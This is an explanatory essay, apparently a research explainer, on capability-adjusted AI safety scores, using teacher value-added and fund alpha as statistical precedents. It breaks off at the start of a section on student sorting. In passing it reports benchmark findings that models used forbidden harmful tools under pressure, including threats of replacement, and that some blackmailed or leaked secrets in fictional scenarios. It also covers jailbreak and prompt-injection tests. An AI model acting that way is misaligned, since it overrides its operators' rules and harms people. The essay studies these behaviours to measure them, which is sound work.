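# Teacher value-added and fund alpha as precedents for capability-adjusted AI safety scores

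## What does it mean to report a score net of a baseline?

A capability-adjusted safety score is an AI model's score on a safety test minus the score expected of a model with its general capability. Safety tests, usually called benchmarks, give a model a fixed set of tasks and measure how often it behaves acceptably, for instance by refusing to help with a crime or ignoring malicious instructions in a document. Capability benchmarks measure how often it answers correctly in subjects such as mathematics, science and law. The two scores often rise or fall together across models, and some researchers want to subtract the common part so that a more capable model is not mistaken for a safer one.

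Economists have made subtractions of this kind for about half a century. In education they estimate a teacher's *value-added*, which is how her students do on a test compared with how students with the same earlier scores usually do. In finance they estimate a fund's *alpha*, which is what the fund earned compared with what its exposure to the stock market would have earned. The American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014) listed pay, tenure and dismissal among the decisions that teachers' value-added was beginning to influence.

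All three scores have the same definition:

adjusted score = measured outcome − outcome predicted from the baseline factor

A *residual* is the part of a score that remains after subtracting the influence of a baseline factor, which statisticians call a covariate. The covariate is students' earlier test scores for teachers, the market's return for funds, and general capability for AI models.

### A line through the dots

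The prediction usually comes from a regression. Each AI model can be plotted as a dot on a chart, with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. A regression with one baseline factor fits the straight line that makes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the dots and the line as small as possible. The line is defined by its intercept, which is its height where capability is zero, and its slope, which is how much it rises for each extra point of capability. A model's residual is the vertical gap between its dot and the line.

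Take an invented panel of models (the panel is simply the set of dots on the chart) for which the line comes out as

expected safety = 40 + 0.5 × capability

Model A has a capability score of 80 and a safety score of 78. Its expected safety score is 40 + 0.5 × 80 = 80, so its adjusted score is −2. Model B has a capability score of 50 and a safety score of 70. Its expected safety score is 65, so its adjusted score is +5. A's raw safety score is eight points higher than B's, but its adjusted score is seven points lower.

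Judging by this test alone, a company choosing between the two would still have reason to prefer A, because A misbehaves less often. The adjusted scores indicate whether each model is safer than is usual at its capability level, which one would want to know before crediting a developer with good safety work.

The reversal depends entirely on the slope. A is 30 capability points above B, and the adjustment subtracts the slope from A's lead for each of those points, so A's adjusted lead is 8 − 30 × slope. B overtakes A once the slope passes about 0.27. Because the slope comes from the whole panel, adding or dropping other models can reverse the ranking even if A and B don't change.

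The residuals from a fitted line average zero across the panel, however safe the models are. If every developer made its models ten points safer next year, refitting the line would raise the intercept from 40 to 50 and leave every adjusted score unchanged. Adjusted scores can therefore rank models against one another, but they cannot show progress that all the models share.

The residuals also have no linear relation with capability, because anything in the safety scores that rises in step with capability goes into the prediction. If the laboratories with the most capable models also do the most safety work, the regression can't separate the effect of that work from that of capability, and the baseline includes some of the work's effect.

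### Teacher value-added

The teacher case has more terms. Koedel, Mihaly and Rockoff (2015), in *Value-Added Modeling*, set out the usual equation, which in words is roughly this:

current score = (coefficient × prior score) + student characteristics + teacher effect + error

The model also includes a constant, and most versions add characteristics of the class and school. The prior score has to stand in for everything that happened to the student before this year, including earlier teachers and family, and in some versions for ability too.

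Researchers commonly put test scores on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 (the standard deviation measures typical distance from the average). According to Koedel and colleagues, the coefficient on the prior score is usually between 0.6 and 0.8. If it is 0.7, a hypothetical student who scored 1.0 last year and is average in every other respect has a predicted score of 0.7. If she scores 0.8, she has done 0.1 better than predicted, even though her score has dropped. The coefficient is below one partly because a high score in any one year is partly due to luck, which does not carry over.

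Some studies set the coefficient on last year's score to one instead of estimating it, so the outcome becomes the student's gain since last year. The same student then counts as −0.2. Both methods are value-added models, but she does well only under the one that estimates the coefficient.

A teacher's raw value-added is roughly the average of these residuals across her students. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013) calculated such residuals in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, using records from a large American school district. Their controls included nonlinear functions of prior mathematics and English scores, ethnicity, gender, age, absences, suspensions and special-education status, as well as class and school averages of these variables. Each student's residual combined the teacher's effect with every other influence that the controls missed.

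If better teachers tend to get stronger students, a regression that ignores who taught whom will attribute some of the teachers' effect to the students' prior scores. Koedel and colleagues describe this as a risk of over-correcting. Chetty and colleagues guarded against it by estimating the coefficients on their controls only from differences among students of the same teacher, so that a teacher's average quality could not affect them. The precaution made almost no difference in their data. Value-added estimates made without it correlated at 0.98 with the originals, because most of the variation in the controls was within classrooms, not between them.

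### Shrinkage

An average over 25 children is a noisy thing. A few of them slept badly, a few guessed well. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in a score that reflects real differences between teachers, and when teacher quality is constant over time it is easy to calculate:

reliability = variance of teacher effects ÷ (variance of teacher effects + variance of the noise in a teacher's average)

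Suppose teacher effects have a standard deviation of 0.10, which is near the published estimates, and students' residuals have one of 0.50. Squaring these gives a variance of 0.01 for teachers and 0.25 for a single student's noise. Averaging over a class of 25 divides the noise variance by 25, to 0.01. Reliability after one year is then 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.5. With three classes, the noise variance falls to a third of 0.01, and reliability rises to 0.75.

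Shrinkage multiplies a teacher's raw average by its reliability, which moves her estimate towards that of the average teacher. A teacher whose students beat their predictions by an average of 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.10 after one year, and 0.15 if she keeps up the same average for three years. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) quotes the documentation of a commercial value-added system used across the United States, in which each teacher is treated as average until there is enough evidence to move her estimate away from the average.

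This calculation leaves out shocks that affect a whole class on a given day, such as building work outside the window or one very disruptive child, which do not average away with more students. Chetty and colleagues put the standard deviation of these shocks at about 0.11 in middle schools, as large as that of teacher effects. Adding a shock of that size to the example cuts reliability to about 0.31 after one year and 0.58 after three. These lower figures are closer to what they found in elementary schools, where the average residuals of a teacher's classes in adjacent years correlated at about 0.3 in English and 0.43 in mathematics.

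Shrinkage makes estimates less erratic by biasing them towards the average, so an outstanding teacher in her first year will look ordinary. Koedel and colleagues note that the procedure is increasingly common, but cite two studies that found only limited gains in accuracy from it. Shrinkage changes the ranking of teachers only when some have taught many more students than others.

### Fund alpha

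A fund that holds shares will mostly go up when the stock market goes up, and its manager deserves no credit for that. Nor is it enough to subtract the market's return, because funds differ in how much risk they take. Jensen (1968), in *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964*, handled both problems with one regression:

fund return above the risk-free rate = alpha + beta × (market return above the risk-free rate) + error

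The risk-free rate is the return an investor could have earned without taking risk. Jensen used the yield on one-year government bonds. Beta is how much the fund's return moves, on average, when the market's return moves by one percentage point.

Unlike the chart of AI models, the chart behind this regression covers a single fund, and each dot is a period of time. The slope of the line is the fund's beta, and the intercept is its alpha, which is what the fund would earn, on average, in a period when the market returned only the risk-free rate. Alpha also equals the fund's average outcome minus its average predicted outcome. McGraw Hill's textbook supplement *Measuring fund performance* writes alpha as that subtraction and then gives the regression as the way to estimate it.

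Suppose a fund with a beta of 1.3 earns 12% over the risk-free rate while the market earns 10% over it. The fund's predicted return over the risk-free rate is 1.3 × 10% = 13%, so its alpha is −1%, even though it beat the market by two percentage points. An investor who borrowed $30 for every $100 of her own and invested it all in the market would have had the same market exposure and earned one percentage point more than the fund, assuming she could borrow at the risk-free rate.

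Jensen applied the regression to 115 funds, with between 10 and 20 yearly returns for each. The funds were cautious on the whole, with an average beta of 0.84, so comparing their returns directly with the market's would have been unfair. They still fell short after the adjustment, with an average alpha of −1.1% a year net of expenses and −0.4% with management expenses added back. Only three funds had significantly positive alphas at the 5% level, fewer than the five or six expected by chance if all 115 true alphas were zero.

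Alpha has a meaningful zero, which the other adjusted scores lack. In Jensen's model, a person who picks shares at random and holds them should get an alpha of zero before costs, so it makes sense to report that funds as a group did badly. Jensen complained that earlier work could only rank funds against each other. The same complaint applies to teacher value-added, because researchers set the average teacher to zero by convention, and to any safety residual from a line fitted to the same models being scored.

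Jensen also noticed that measurement error in a baseline factor can bias the adjusted score. In the ten years to 1964, with expenses added back, 60 funds had positive alphas and 55 had negative ones. He warned against making much of this difference because his market index contained measurement error. Random error in a baseline factor flattens the fitted slope, so beta comes out too low. In a rising market, that makes the predicted return too low and alpha too high. Similarly, if a capability score is a noisy measure of capability, and safety rises with capability, the fitted slope will tend to be too shallow and the most capable models will look better after adjustment than they should. In the invented example, a slope of 0.25 instead of 0.5 would put Model A back in front.

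Later work added more baseline factors. The equation keeps its shape and grows extra terms:

fund return above the risk-free rate = alpha + (beta × market) + (loading × size) + (loading × value) + (loading × momentum) + error

Each factor is the return on a simple rule for picking shares: small companies over large ones (size), companies that are cheap relative to their accounting value over expensive ones (value, or book-to-market), and recent winners over recent losers (momentum). A fund's loading on a factor measures how strongly its return moves with that factor, as beta does for the market. CXO Advisory, summarising a 2012 paper by Sharon Garyn-Tal and Beni Lauterbach, lists models with one to five factors, the fifth being the fund's style. Suppose the fund above keeps its beta of 1.3 but also has a loading of 0.5 on the size factor, in a year when that factor returned 2%. Its predicted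 return rises to 14% and its alpha drops to −2%, so alpha depends on which factors the analyst includes.

### One dot per model

For AI models, the baseline is typically a capability composite, a single number that combines several capability benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) put twelve benchmarks on a common scale and used their first principal component, the weighted sum along which the models differed most. This component captured about 71% of the variance in the twelve scores across the 26 chat models in the main analysis. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) took a plain average of two tests, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), after putting both on a common scale.

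Wang and colleagues went on to compute residuals. They converted scores to ranks, so that a single extreme model could not distort the fitted line, and regressed those ranks on capability rank. They did this for a safety score and for an outside measure of behaviour, then checked whether the two sets of residuals were correlated. Each data point was one recorded version of a model, run once per benchmark, and the adjusted comparisons on their original panel used 19 to 21 of these versions.

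Chetty and colleagues estimated value-added from 7.6 million rows, one for each student, subject and year. Capability-adjusted AI safety scores rest on far fewer observations, so a residual means something different for them.

The teacher equation has separate terms for the teacher effect and the error, and averaging over many students separates the two. Fund data allow something similar. Jensen had only yearly returns, but analysts now commonly use monthly ones, and with five years of them the regression can estimate both alpha and its uncertainty. An AI model usually contributes only one data point. Its vertical distance from the regression line combines whatever is special about the model with any measurement error, and the regression cannot separate them.

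A benchmark with many items still gives only one dot per model, because every item for a given model comes with the same capability score, whereas each student in a class has her own prior score. R-Judge, one of the safety tests that Wang and colleagues ran, contains 571 records for the model to label as safe or unsafe. More records make the height of the dot more precise, but with 20 models the slope is still estimated from 20 dots.

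The estimate also lacks the protection that Chetty and colleagues had against over-correction. They could estimate the coefficient within classrooms, where most of the variation was. With one dot per model, all the variation in capability is between models. If capable models tend to come from careful developers, reanalyzing the same 20 dots can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of the developer's care.

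Repeated measurement helps with part of this. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous tools under pressure, ran its evaluation three times, which at least shows how much scores vary between runs. Shrinkage requires an estimate of that variation. For capability, however, *PropensityBench* plotted only one point per model, comparing overall safety with a popularity rating from LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The correlation was about 0.10. Subtracting a baseline changes scores substantially only when capability predicts them. The square of the correlation is the share of the variance that a straight line accounts for, here about 1%, so the adjustment would have left the scores almost unchanged.

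*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) is unusual in having more than one data point per model. It asked ten models the same 500 general-knowledge questions in ten languages, and measured accuracy and the rate of successful attacks (attempts to get harmful output that worked) for each of the 100 combinations of model and language. Higher accuracy went with fewer successful attacks, at a correlation of −0.47. Subtracting each model's average and each language's average brought the correlation to −0.03, so a model that was unusually accurate in some language was no harder to attack in that language. The original correlation therefore came from differences between models and between languages, which can have many causes besides capability.

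The −0.03 slope should be interpreted cautiously. Once the averages are removed, little variation in accuracy remains, and some of it is sampling noise, which pulls the slope toward zero. Skill in a particular language is also narrower than general capability. Still, the design is roughly the AI equivalent of comparing students of the same teacher, and it changed the result much more here than it did in the school district.

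### Naming what is left over

Subtracting the baseline from a score leaves a residual. Calling that residual "skill", "teacher quality" or "safety effort" is an interpretation, and each needs an argument from outside the regression.

Jensen described alpha as the part of the return that was "due solely to the manager's ability to forecast future security prices". That follows if the theory behind the equation is right about what a fund with a given beta should earn. If the theory is wrong, alpha also includes the theory's errors. Pástor and Stambaugh (2000) built a method for evaluating funds that distinguishes a manager's skill from inaccuracy in the pricing model. In their framework, even an investor who rules out skill can have good reason to hold an actively managed fund.

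For teachers, what remains after subtracting the baseline mixes together more influences. Parents may help more at home when a teacher is weak, or less when a teacher is strong, and Koedel and colleagues point out that value-added includes those responses because nobody records them. In a passage that the National Education Policy Center reproduces, the American Statistical Association cautioned that value-added models typically measure correlation, and that factors outside the model may be the real cause of an effect that a district attributes to a teacher. Jacobs and Wallach raise a more basic problem, which is that nobody can observe teacher effectiveness, so every measure of it rests on assumptions, starting with the assumption that test scores capture it. Value-added can still be useful. Chetty and colleagues accept that a model can predict students' scores well without measuring what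 the teacher caused, and they treat the causal reading as a further claim to test against data.

"Safety effort" seems to me the hardest of these labels to defend, given how researchers currently build the scores. AgentHarm, another benchmark that Wang and colleagues ran, gives a model harmful tasks that require software tools and scores how much of each task it completes. A model that tries to do the harm and fails counts as safe. The baseline tests, MMLU and GPQA, measure static knowledge and not tool use. A model that does well on exams but uses tools poorly would therefore fail many of the harmful tasks, score high on safety for its capability level, and have a positive residual, though its developer may have done no safety work at all. Wang and colleagues describe their adjusted results as conditional on the two-test composite and do not claim that they are causal.

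Investors can tolerate some vagueness about what alpha means because they can more or less buy the baseline. Someone who dislikes a fund's alpha can buy the market instead, borrowing some money if she wants a beta of 1.3. Garyn-Tal and Lauterbach, in the paper that CXO Advisory summarises, corrected alphas for the cost of buying the factors through exchange-traded funds. Nobody can buy a model with a capability of 80 and exactly the safety that the line predicts for it. A safety residual therefore has little use apart from its interpretation, so interpreting it correctly matters more than it does for alpha.

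| | Teacher value-added | Fund alpha | Capability-adjusted safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit measured | A teacher | A fund | One version of an AI model |
| Outcome | Students' current test scores | Return above the risk-free rate | Score on a safety benchmark |
| Baseline factor | Students' prior scores, plus student and class characteristics | Market return above the risk-free rate, often with further factors | A capability composite |
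| Observations per unit | Many: a class of students each year | Many: monthly or yearly returns | Usually one |
| What people take the residual to mean | The teacher's effect on learning | The manager's skill | The developer's safety effort |

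## Have safety scores been adjusted for capability before?

Safety scores have been adjusted for capability before, but only in part. In 2024 one group of researchers measured how closely a range of safety scores follow capability, and in 2026 another group subtracted capability to compare safety tests with each other. Neither group aimed to rank models by adjusted safety. The idea of crediting a model only for what its general ability does not predict is older and comes from research on image recognition.

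### Safetywashing

Ren and colleagues worry that developers could pass off a more capable model as a safer one, which they call *safetywashing*. A larger model may score higher on a test of truthfulness simply because it knows more, and its developer can announce the gain as progress on safety. Speed and security are easier to tell apart in ordinary computing, so a company would struggle to sell a faster chip as a more secure one. Ren and colleagues blame safetywashing partly on public relations and partly on researchers who describe capability work as safety work because a funder wants to pay for safety.

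To find out which tests were open to this, they scored 26 chat models on the first principal component of twelve capability benchmarks, including tests of school mathematics, medical knowledge and common-sense reasoning. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, reversing safety scores where needed so that higher always meant safer, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. This is 100% when the two orders are identical and −100% when one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, they note that math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests, correlate at 81.5%, and that capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. They call anything below 40% low.

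The last column of the table below is the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in safety ranks that a straight-line adjustment would remove.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Variance in ranks that capability accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | The model avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 66% |
| MT-Bench | The model gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% | 62% |
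| Human-written jailbreaks | The model resists prompts that people wrote to get around its safety training | −31.4% | 10% |
| Sycophancy | The model does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% | 45% |
| Biosecurity questions (WMDP) | The model lacks knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon | −87.5% | 77% |

Adjusting for capability would remove most of the differences between models on MT-Bench but leave the ranking on human-written jailbreaks much as it was. On the biosecurity questions, it would again remove most of the variation, this time raising the most capable models' scores relative to the others. These models have more knowledge of biology, and the test counts dangerous biology as unsafe, so the regression line predicts low scores for them. A model would get a positive residual for having less knowledge of dangerous biology than is usual at its capability level.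 That residual is a sensible way to judge a method for removing such knowledge, but someone worried about an actual weapon would need the raw score, which measures how much of the knowledge the model has.

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests they examined mostly tracked capability. It was hard to predict which ones would. ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral considerations, had a correlation of 82.2% with capability. The correlation was −49.9% for MACHIAVELLI, which uses text adventure games to test whether models behave ruthlessly. Tests of moral knowledge may therefore track capability more than tests of behaviour do, but Ren and colleagues advise against relying on that distinction for a new test before measuring its correlation with capability. These figures are out of date because the models tested were from 2023 and 2024.

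Ren and colleagues calculated a correlation with capability for each safety test, but not an adjusted score for each model. They recommend that every new safety test report its correlation with capability, and that researchers design tests with a low one. They do not recommend subtracting capability from the scores afterwards.

Their example of good design is calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a model gave and what turned out to be true. Lower is better. It splits into two parts:

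Brier score = calibration error + refinement

Calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Refinement is the average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. Suppose one model is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time, and another is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. Both have zero calibration error, so their Brier scores consist only of refinement: 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the first and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the second. Judged by Brier score, the second model looks much better calibrated, although it is only more accurate.

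Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the square root of the calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation. Dropping the Brier score's refinement term, which leaves only the calibration error, removes most of the influence of capability. This adjustment requires no regression, so a model's score does not depend on which other models are in the panel. Few safety tests have a formula that can be split this way.

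Ren and colleagues prefer to account for capability in a test's design rather than by adjusting its scores, because they doubt that researchers will keep making the adjustment. If a safety test is popular and its scores rise with capability, they expect researchers to drop any convention that removes the easy gains. They point to research on image classifiers, where early work proposed measures that controlled for capability and later work gradually returned to measures that did not.

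BBQ, a test of social bias, is another example. Its ambiguous questions leave out the information needed to answer, and its disambiguated questions supply it. Scores on the disambiguated questions, which serve only as a point of comparison, had a 76.8% correlation with capability, compared with −37.3% for the ambiguous ones. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on the disambiguated questions as a safety measure for its Gemma models.

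This is weak evidence for a general rule about researchers' habits, and the same passage contains a counterexample. Researchers who work on detecting unfamiliar inputs commonly hold the model constant when they compare methods. Still, the worry applies to capability-adjusted safety scores, because a developer whose model does well on the raw score and badly on the adjusted one has an obvious reason to publish the raw one.

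### Adjusted scores for image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that names the object in a photograph. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), the early work that Ren and colleagues had in mind, Hendrycks and Dietterich tested classifiers on pictures spoiled by noise, blur and simulated weather. A classifier that does better on clean pictures tends to do better on spoiled ones too. Their *relative corruption error* therefore counts only the extra mistakes:

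relative corruption error = (error on spoiled pictures − error on clean pictures) ÷ (the same difference for a reference classifier)

Say the reference classifier goes from 40% error on clean pictures to 80% on spoiled ones, a rise of 40 points. Classifier A goes from 25% to 55%, so its relative corruption error is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. Classifier B goes from 10% to 45% and gets 35 ÷ 40 = 0.875. B makes fewer mistakes on spoiled pictures and still comes out as less robust. (These figures are invented.)

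Using the difference between a model's accuracy on clean and corrupted images assumes that each extra point on clean images should bring exactly one extra point on corrupted images, whether or not it does. Value-added models that set the coefficient on last year's score to one rest on the same kind of assumption.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, estimated the relation instead. They collected 204 classifiers and compared their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, with their accuracy on newer sets such as ImageNetV2, which other researchers had put together as a reproduction of the original test. They define *effective robustness* as

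ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here f is a classifier, acc₁ is its accuracy on the original test and acc₂ is its accuracy on the new one. The function β gives the expected accuracy on the new test for a given accuracy on the original. In the paper's example, one classifier scores 80% on the original test and 75% on the new one, and another scores 90% and 76%. If β predicted 68% for the first and 79% for the second (figures I made up to show the arithmetic), their effective robustness would be +7 and −3 points.

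The meaning of zero effective robustness depends on which classifiers are used to fit β. Taori and colleagues used only the 78 standard ones, whose makers had not tried to make them robust. Zero therefore means "as robust as an ordinary classifier of this accuracy", and if all classifiers became more robust next year, all their scores could go up. This makes zero meaningful in roughly the way it is for fund alpha. AI safety has no obvious counterpart to the 78 standard classifiers. Developers train nearly every chat model they release to refuse some requests, so a line fitted to chat models already includes a typical amount of safety work.

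The line also fitted far better than anything in the safety literature. Among standard classifiers, accuracy on the original test explained practically all the variance in accuracy on ImageNetV2 (r² was 1.00 to two decimals). The relationship was linear only after a logit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. With so little scatter, even small residuals were worth discussing. The largest among the more accurate classifiers was 2.1 points, for one trained on 11,000 object categories instead of the usual 1,000. More data did not always help, and a classifier trained on 300 million images had a residual of −0.23.

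Effective robustness can mislead on its own, because a technique can raise it by making a classifier worse. Taori and colleagues therefore report a companion measure, *relative robustness*, which is the accuracy of the treated classifier on the new test minus that of the same classifier without the treatment:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

They wanted a useful technique to score above zero on both measures, and few did. One of their tests counts a classifier's worst answer among nearly identical neighbouring video frames. Classifiers with adversarial training (practice on images altered to fool them) had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on this test. Their average relative robustness, calculated for one common design, was −8.5 points. These classifiers did well for their accuracy, but the training had lowered their accuracy so much that they made more mistakes on the difficult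 frames than classifiers without it.

The same thing could happen with safety. On the invented line from the previous section, expected safety is 40 + 0.5 × capability, so a model with capability 80 and safety 80 has a residual of zero. If a safety technique cut its capability to 60 and its safety to 75, its expected safety would fall to 70 and its residual would rise to +5, even though it would misbehave more often. A developer can catch this by comparing its own model before and after applying the technique.

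### An audit of agent-safety tests

Wang and colleagues did calculate residuals for safety scores. A developer choosing a model to act as an agent, using software tools on someone's behalf, may look at a single safety score, and the researchers wanted to know whether it matters which one.

They ran up to 22 models from nine developers on four tests. Two of the tests, R-Judge and AgentHarm, appeared in the previous section. The other two, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, measure whether an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in the material it reads. Only five models completed AgentDojo, which is too few to draw any conclusions. For the capability composite, they gave every model the same 500 MMLU questions and 198 GPQA questions instead of relying on developers' published scores.

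Some of the trouble they found comes before any adjustment. R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would catch all of them, and 52.7% of its warnings would be correct, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.690

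Five of the 21 models with usable results had lower F1 scores than a program that always answers "unsafe". They scored between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records as safe but beat that program by only 0.012. Subtracting the score predicted from capability would make the problem worse. F1 correlated with MMLU at +0.76, so a program that knew nothing and always answered "unsafe" would have a low predicted F1 and a large positive residual.

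How much a capability adjustment would subtract also depends on the scoring rule. When Wang and colleagues scored R-Judge by balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records, the correlation with MMLU was +0.71. When they counted only the safe records that a model correctly passed, it was +0.16. Based on the squared correlations, MMLU accounts for about half the variance in ranks under the first rule and less than 3% under the second, even though both rules score the same answers.

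InjecAgent has a different problem. Weak models often produce output that the scorer cannot parse. Llama-3.1-8B gave a valid answer on only 116 of 300 items. It resisted 31.9% of the attacks if invalid answers are excluded, 12.3% if they count as successful attacks, and 73.7% if they count as safe. More capable models gave more valid answers (correlation +0.55), so the treatment of invalid answers affects the slope of any capability adjustment as well as the scores.

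Llama-3.1-8B also shows how little the tests agree. Of the 18 models that completed all three of the larger tests, it was the safest on AgentHarm and the worst at recognising safe records on R-Judge. With only seven models, Wang and colleagues had found a correlation of −0.64 between those two measures and interpreted it as a trade-off, but with all 18 the correlation was +0.02. They then drew random sets of seven from the 18, and a quarter of the sets had correlations of at least 0.5 in either direction, so a panel of seven will quite often show a strong correlation by chance.

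In the final part of the audit, the researchers used residuals to compare safety scores with three outside measures of behaviour. If a model's capability rank predicts that it will come twelfth on a safety test and it comes second, its residual is ten places. To judge whether a correlation between two sets of residuals could be due to chance, they shuffled one set 99,999 times and counted how often the shuffled data gave a correlation at least as strong.

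The first outside measure was success at 40 retail tasks from the τ²-bench test. Capability had a correlation of +0.60 with success. After the study adjusted for capability, the correlations for the three safety tests were −0.09 (R-Judge, scored on the safe records), +0.16 (InjecAgent) and −0.23 (AgentHarm). None was distinguishable from zero, but this doesn't show that safety has no bearing on usefulness. With 18 models, a true correlation would have to be about 0.62 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For AgentHarm, the plausible range ran from −0.79 to +0.23.

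For the second measure, Wang and colleagues put models in fictional situations where blackmailing someone or leaking secrets would serve the model's goal. Mistral-Large did one or the other in 85% of its decisions, and o3-mini in 1%. Across 21 models, capability correlated at −0.44 with good behaviour, so the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. They then added 19 newer models. The correlation was +0.07 among the new models and −0.16 across all 40.

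This doesn't establish that newer models are different, because the 95% interval for the change between the two panels (−0.25 to +0.78) includes zero. But anyone publishing adjusted scores has to use some slope, and the two panels' estimates would lead to different adjustments. Capability accounts for about 19% of the variance in ranks on the first panel and under 3% on the second. Switching to the second panel's slope would change the original 21 models' adjusted scores even if nobody retested them.

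The third measure was resistance to jailbreaks, tested with 50 forbidden requests under each of three well-known templates. AgentHarm's correlation with this measure was +0.72 after adjustment, across 19 models. It was the only one of the audit's nine adjusted correlations that could be distinguished from chance. Because models from one developer tend to be similar, Wang and colleagues also resampled whole developers instead of single models, which gave a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97.

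That result is only limited support for adjusted safety scores. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so one would expect them to agree. Capability was almost unrelated to jailbreak resistance on this panel (+0.08), so the adjustment barely changed the jailbreak ranks. Two models also had no usable AgentHarm score. If both had scored 0.90 for safety, the correlation would drop to +0.46 and the interval would include zero. However, the result does not seem to come from models that refuse everything, because AgentHarm scores were unrelated to how often a model refused harmless requests.

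In a larger panel of 41 models, big differences between developers remained after adjustment. Wang and colleagues looked at the seven developers with at least three models each and estimated how much of the variation in adjusted ranks was between developers. The effect sizes were 0.34 for the blackmail and leaking scenarios and 0.57 for jailbreaks, where 1 would mean that the developer accounted for all the variation. Three models with about the same capability score, o3-mini, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3, scored 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19 for good behaviour in the scenarios. Safety work is one possible reason for the differences between developers, but a developer's models have much else in common.

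A single line may also fit such data poorly. Among OpenAI's eight models, the more capable ones tended to behave better in the scenarios, with a correlation of +0.59. Among Mistral's four, each more capable model behaved worse. These figures are very uncertain because there are so few models per developer, but if they are even roughly right, the line fitted to the whole panel describes hardly any of the developers in it.

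Wang and colleagues describe their whole analysis as exploratory because they planned the later stages after seeing the earlier results. They still recommend adjusting for a measured capability composite, as long as researchers state what it leaves out. Ren and colleagues recommend better tests. The two recommendations are compatible, but the audit gives some reason to improve the tests first, because no adjustment could have fixed R-Judge's F1.

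### Taking capability out of the test

*PropensityBench* is an attempt at such a test. It is meant to measure what a model is inclined to do separately from what it is able to do, so it supplies the ability. In each scenario, the model has a task and two tools that would both complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid using the harmful tool and spell out the consequences. The safe tool then fails every time with an error that the model cannot fix, while up to twelve increasingly urgent messages arrive about deadlines, money or the threat of replacement. A model's score is the share of scenarios in which it ends up using the harmful tool.

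With no pressure, most models rarely used the harmful tool. OpenAI's o3 used it in about 2% of scenarios, though Qwen 3 8B did so in about 58%. At full pressure, the average over all models was 46.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79.0%. When asked, the models identified the harmful tools as unsafe more than 99% of the time, so ignorance doesn't explain their behaviour. Wording still affected it. When the designers gave the harmful tools innocent-sounding names but kept the warnings, o4-mini's rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

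The design seems to have worked, since the correlation with LMArena ratings is only about 0.10. But those ratings are a rough measure of capability. Ren and colleagues found that an earlier version of them had a correlation of 0.621 with their capability score. If the other factors that affect the ratings are unrelated to safety, the correlation with capability itself would be about 0.10 ÷ 0.62 = 0.16. Capability would then account for less than 3% of the variance, and subtracting it would still change very little.

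The scores may still depend partly on ability, because the harmful tool needs no inputs, whereas a model has to gather several pieces of information before it can call the safe one correctly. A less capable model might give up on the safe tool for that reason alone. The designers measure competence with the tools separately, which helps to identify such cases.

Other recent benchmarks include capability in the test and report it alongside safety. *XL-SafetyBench* includes regressions that come close to an adjusted score, but for languages rather than models. Its ten models were about equally accurate on general-knowledge questions in English (89.2%) and Spanish (87.7%), but attacks succeeded more often in Spanish (48.3%) than in English (34.5%). Adding language to a regression that already included the model and its accuracy explained a further 3.4% of the variance in attack success. Part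 of that may be due to the countries in the test scenarios, because the data cannot separate country from language.

*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's circumstances, comes closer to a published adjustment for each model. It gives each model a capability score and a harm score (higher is safer) and reports the gap between them. GPT-6.1-sol had the highest capability score of the 15 models and the widest gap, at 1.09 points.

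Like relative corruption error, a plain gap assumes a slope of one, but the benchmark's results suggest a much lower slope. Between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, capability rose by 0.71 points and the harm score fell by 0.09. Between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, capability rose by 0.61 and the harm score fell by 0.11. Kimi K2.6 was 1.06 points less capable than GPT-6.1-sol and almost as safe, so its gap was about one point narrower. With a slope of 0.1, the adjustment would separate the two models by only about a tenth of a point.

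## Does controlling for prior achievement remove the bias from student sorting?

Controlling for last year's test scores removes most of the bias in teacher value-added. Economists disagree about whether the remaining bias is close to zero or closer to 15%, and even an estimate near zero would not show that every teacher gets a fair score. This *sorting bias* arises when some teachers regularly get easier or harder students in ways that the controls miss, which can happen because schools know things about children that are not in the data.

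### How schools match students with teachers

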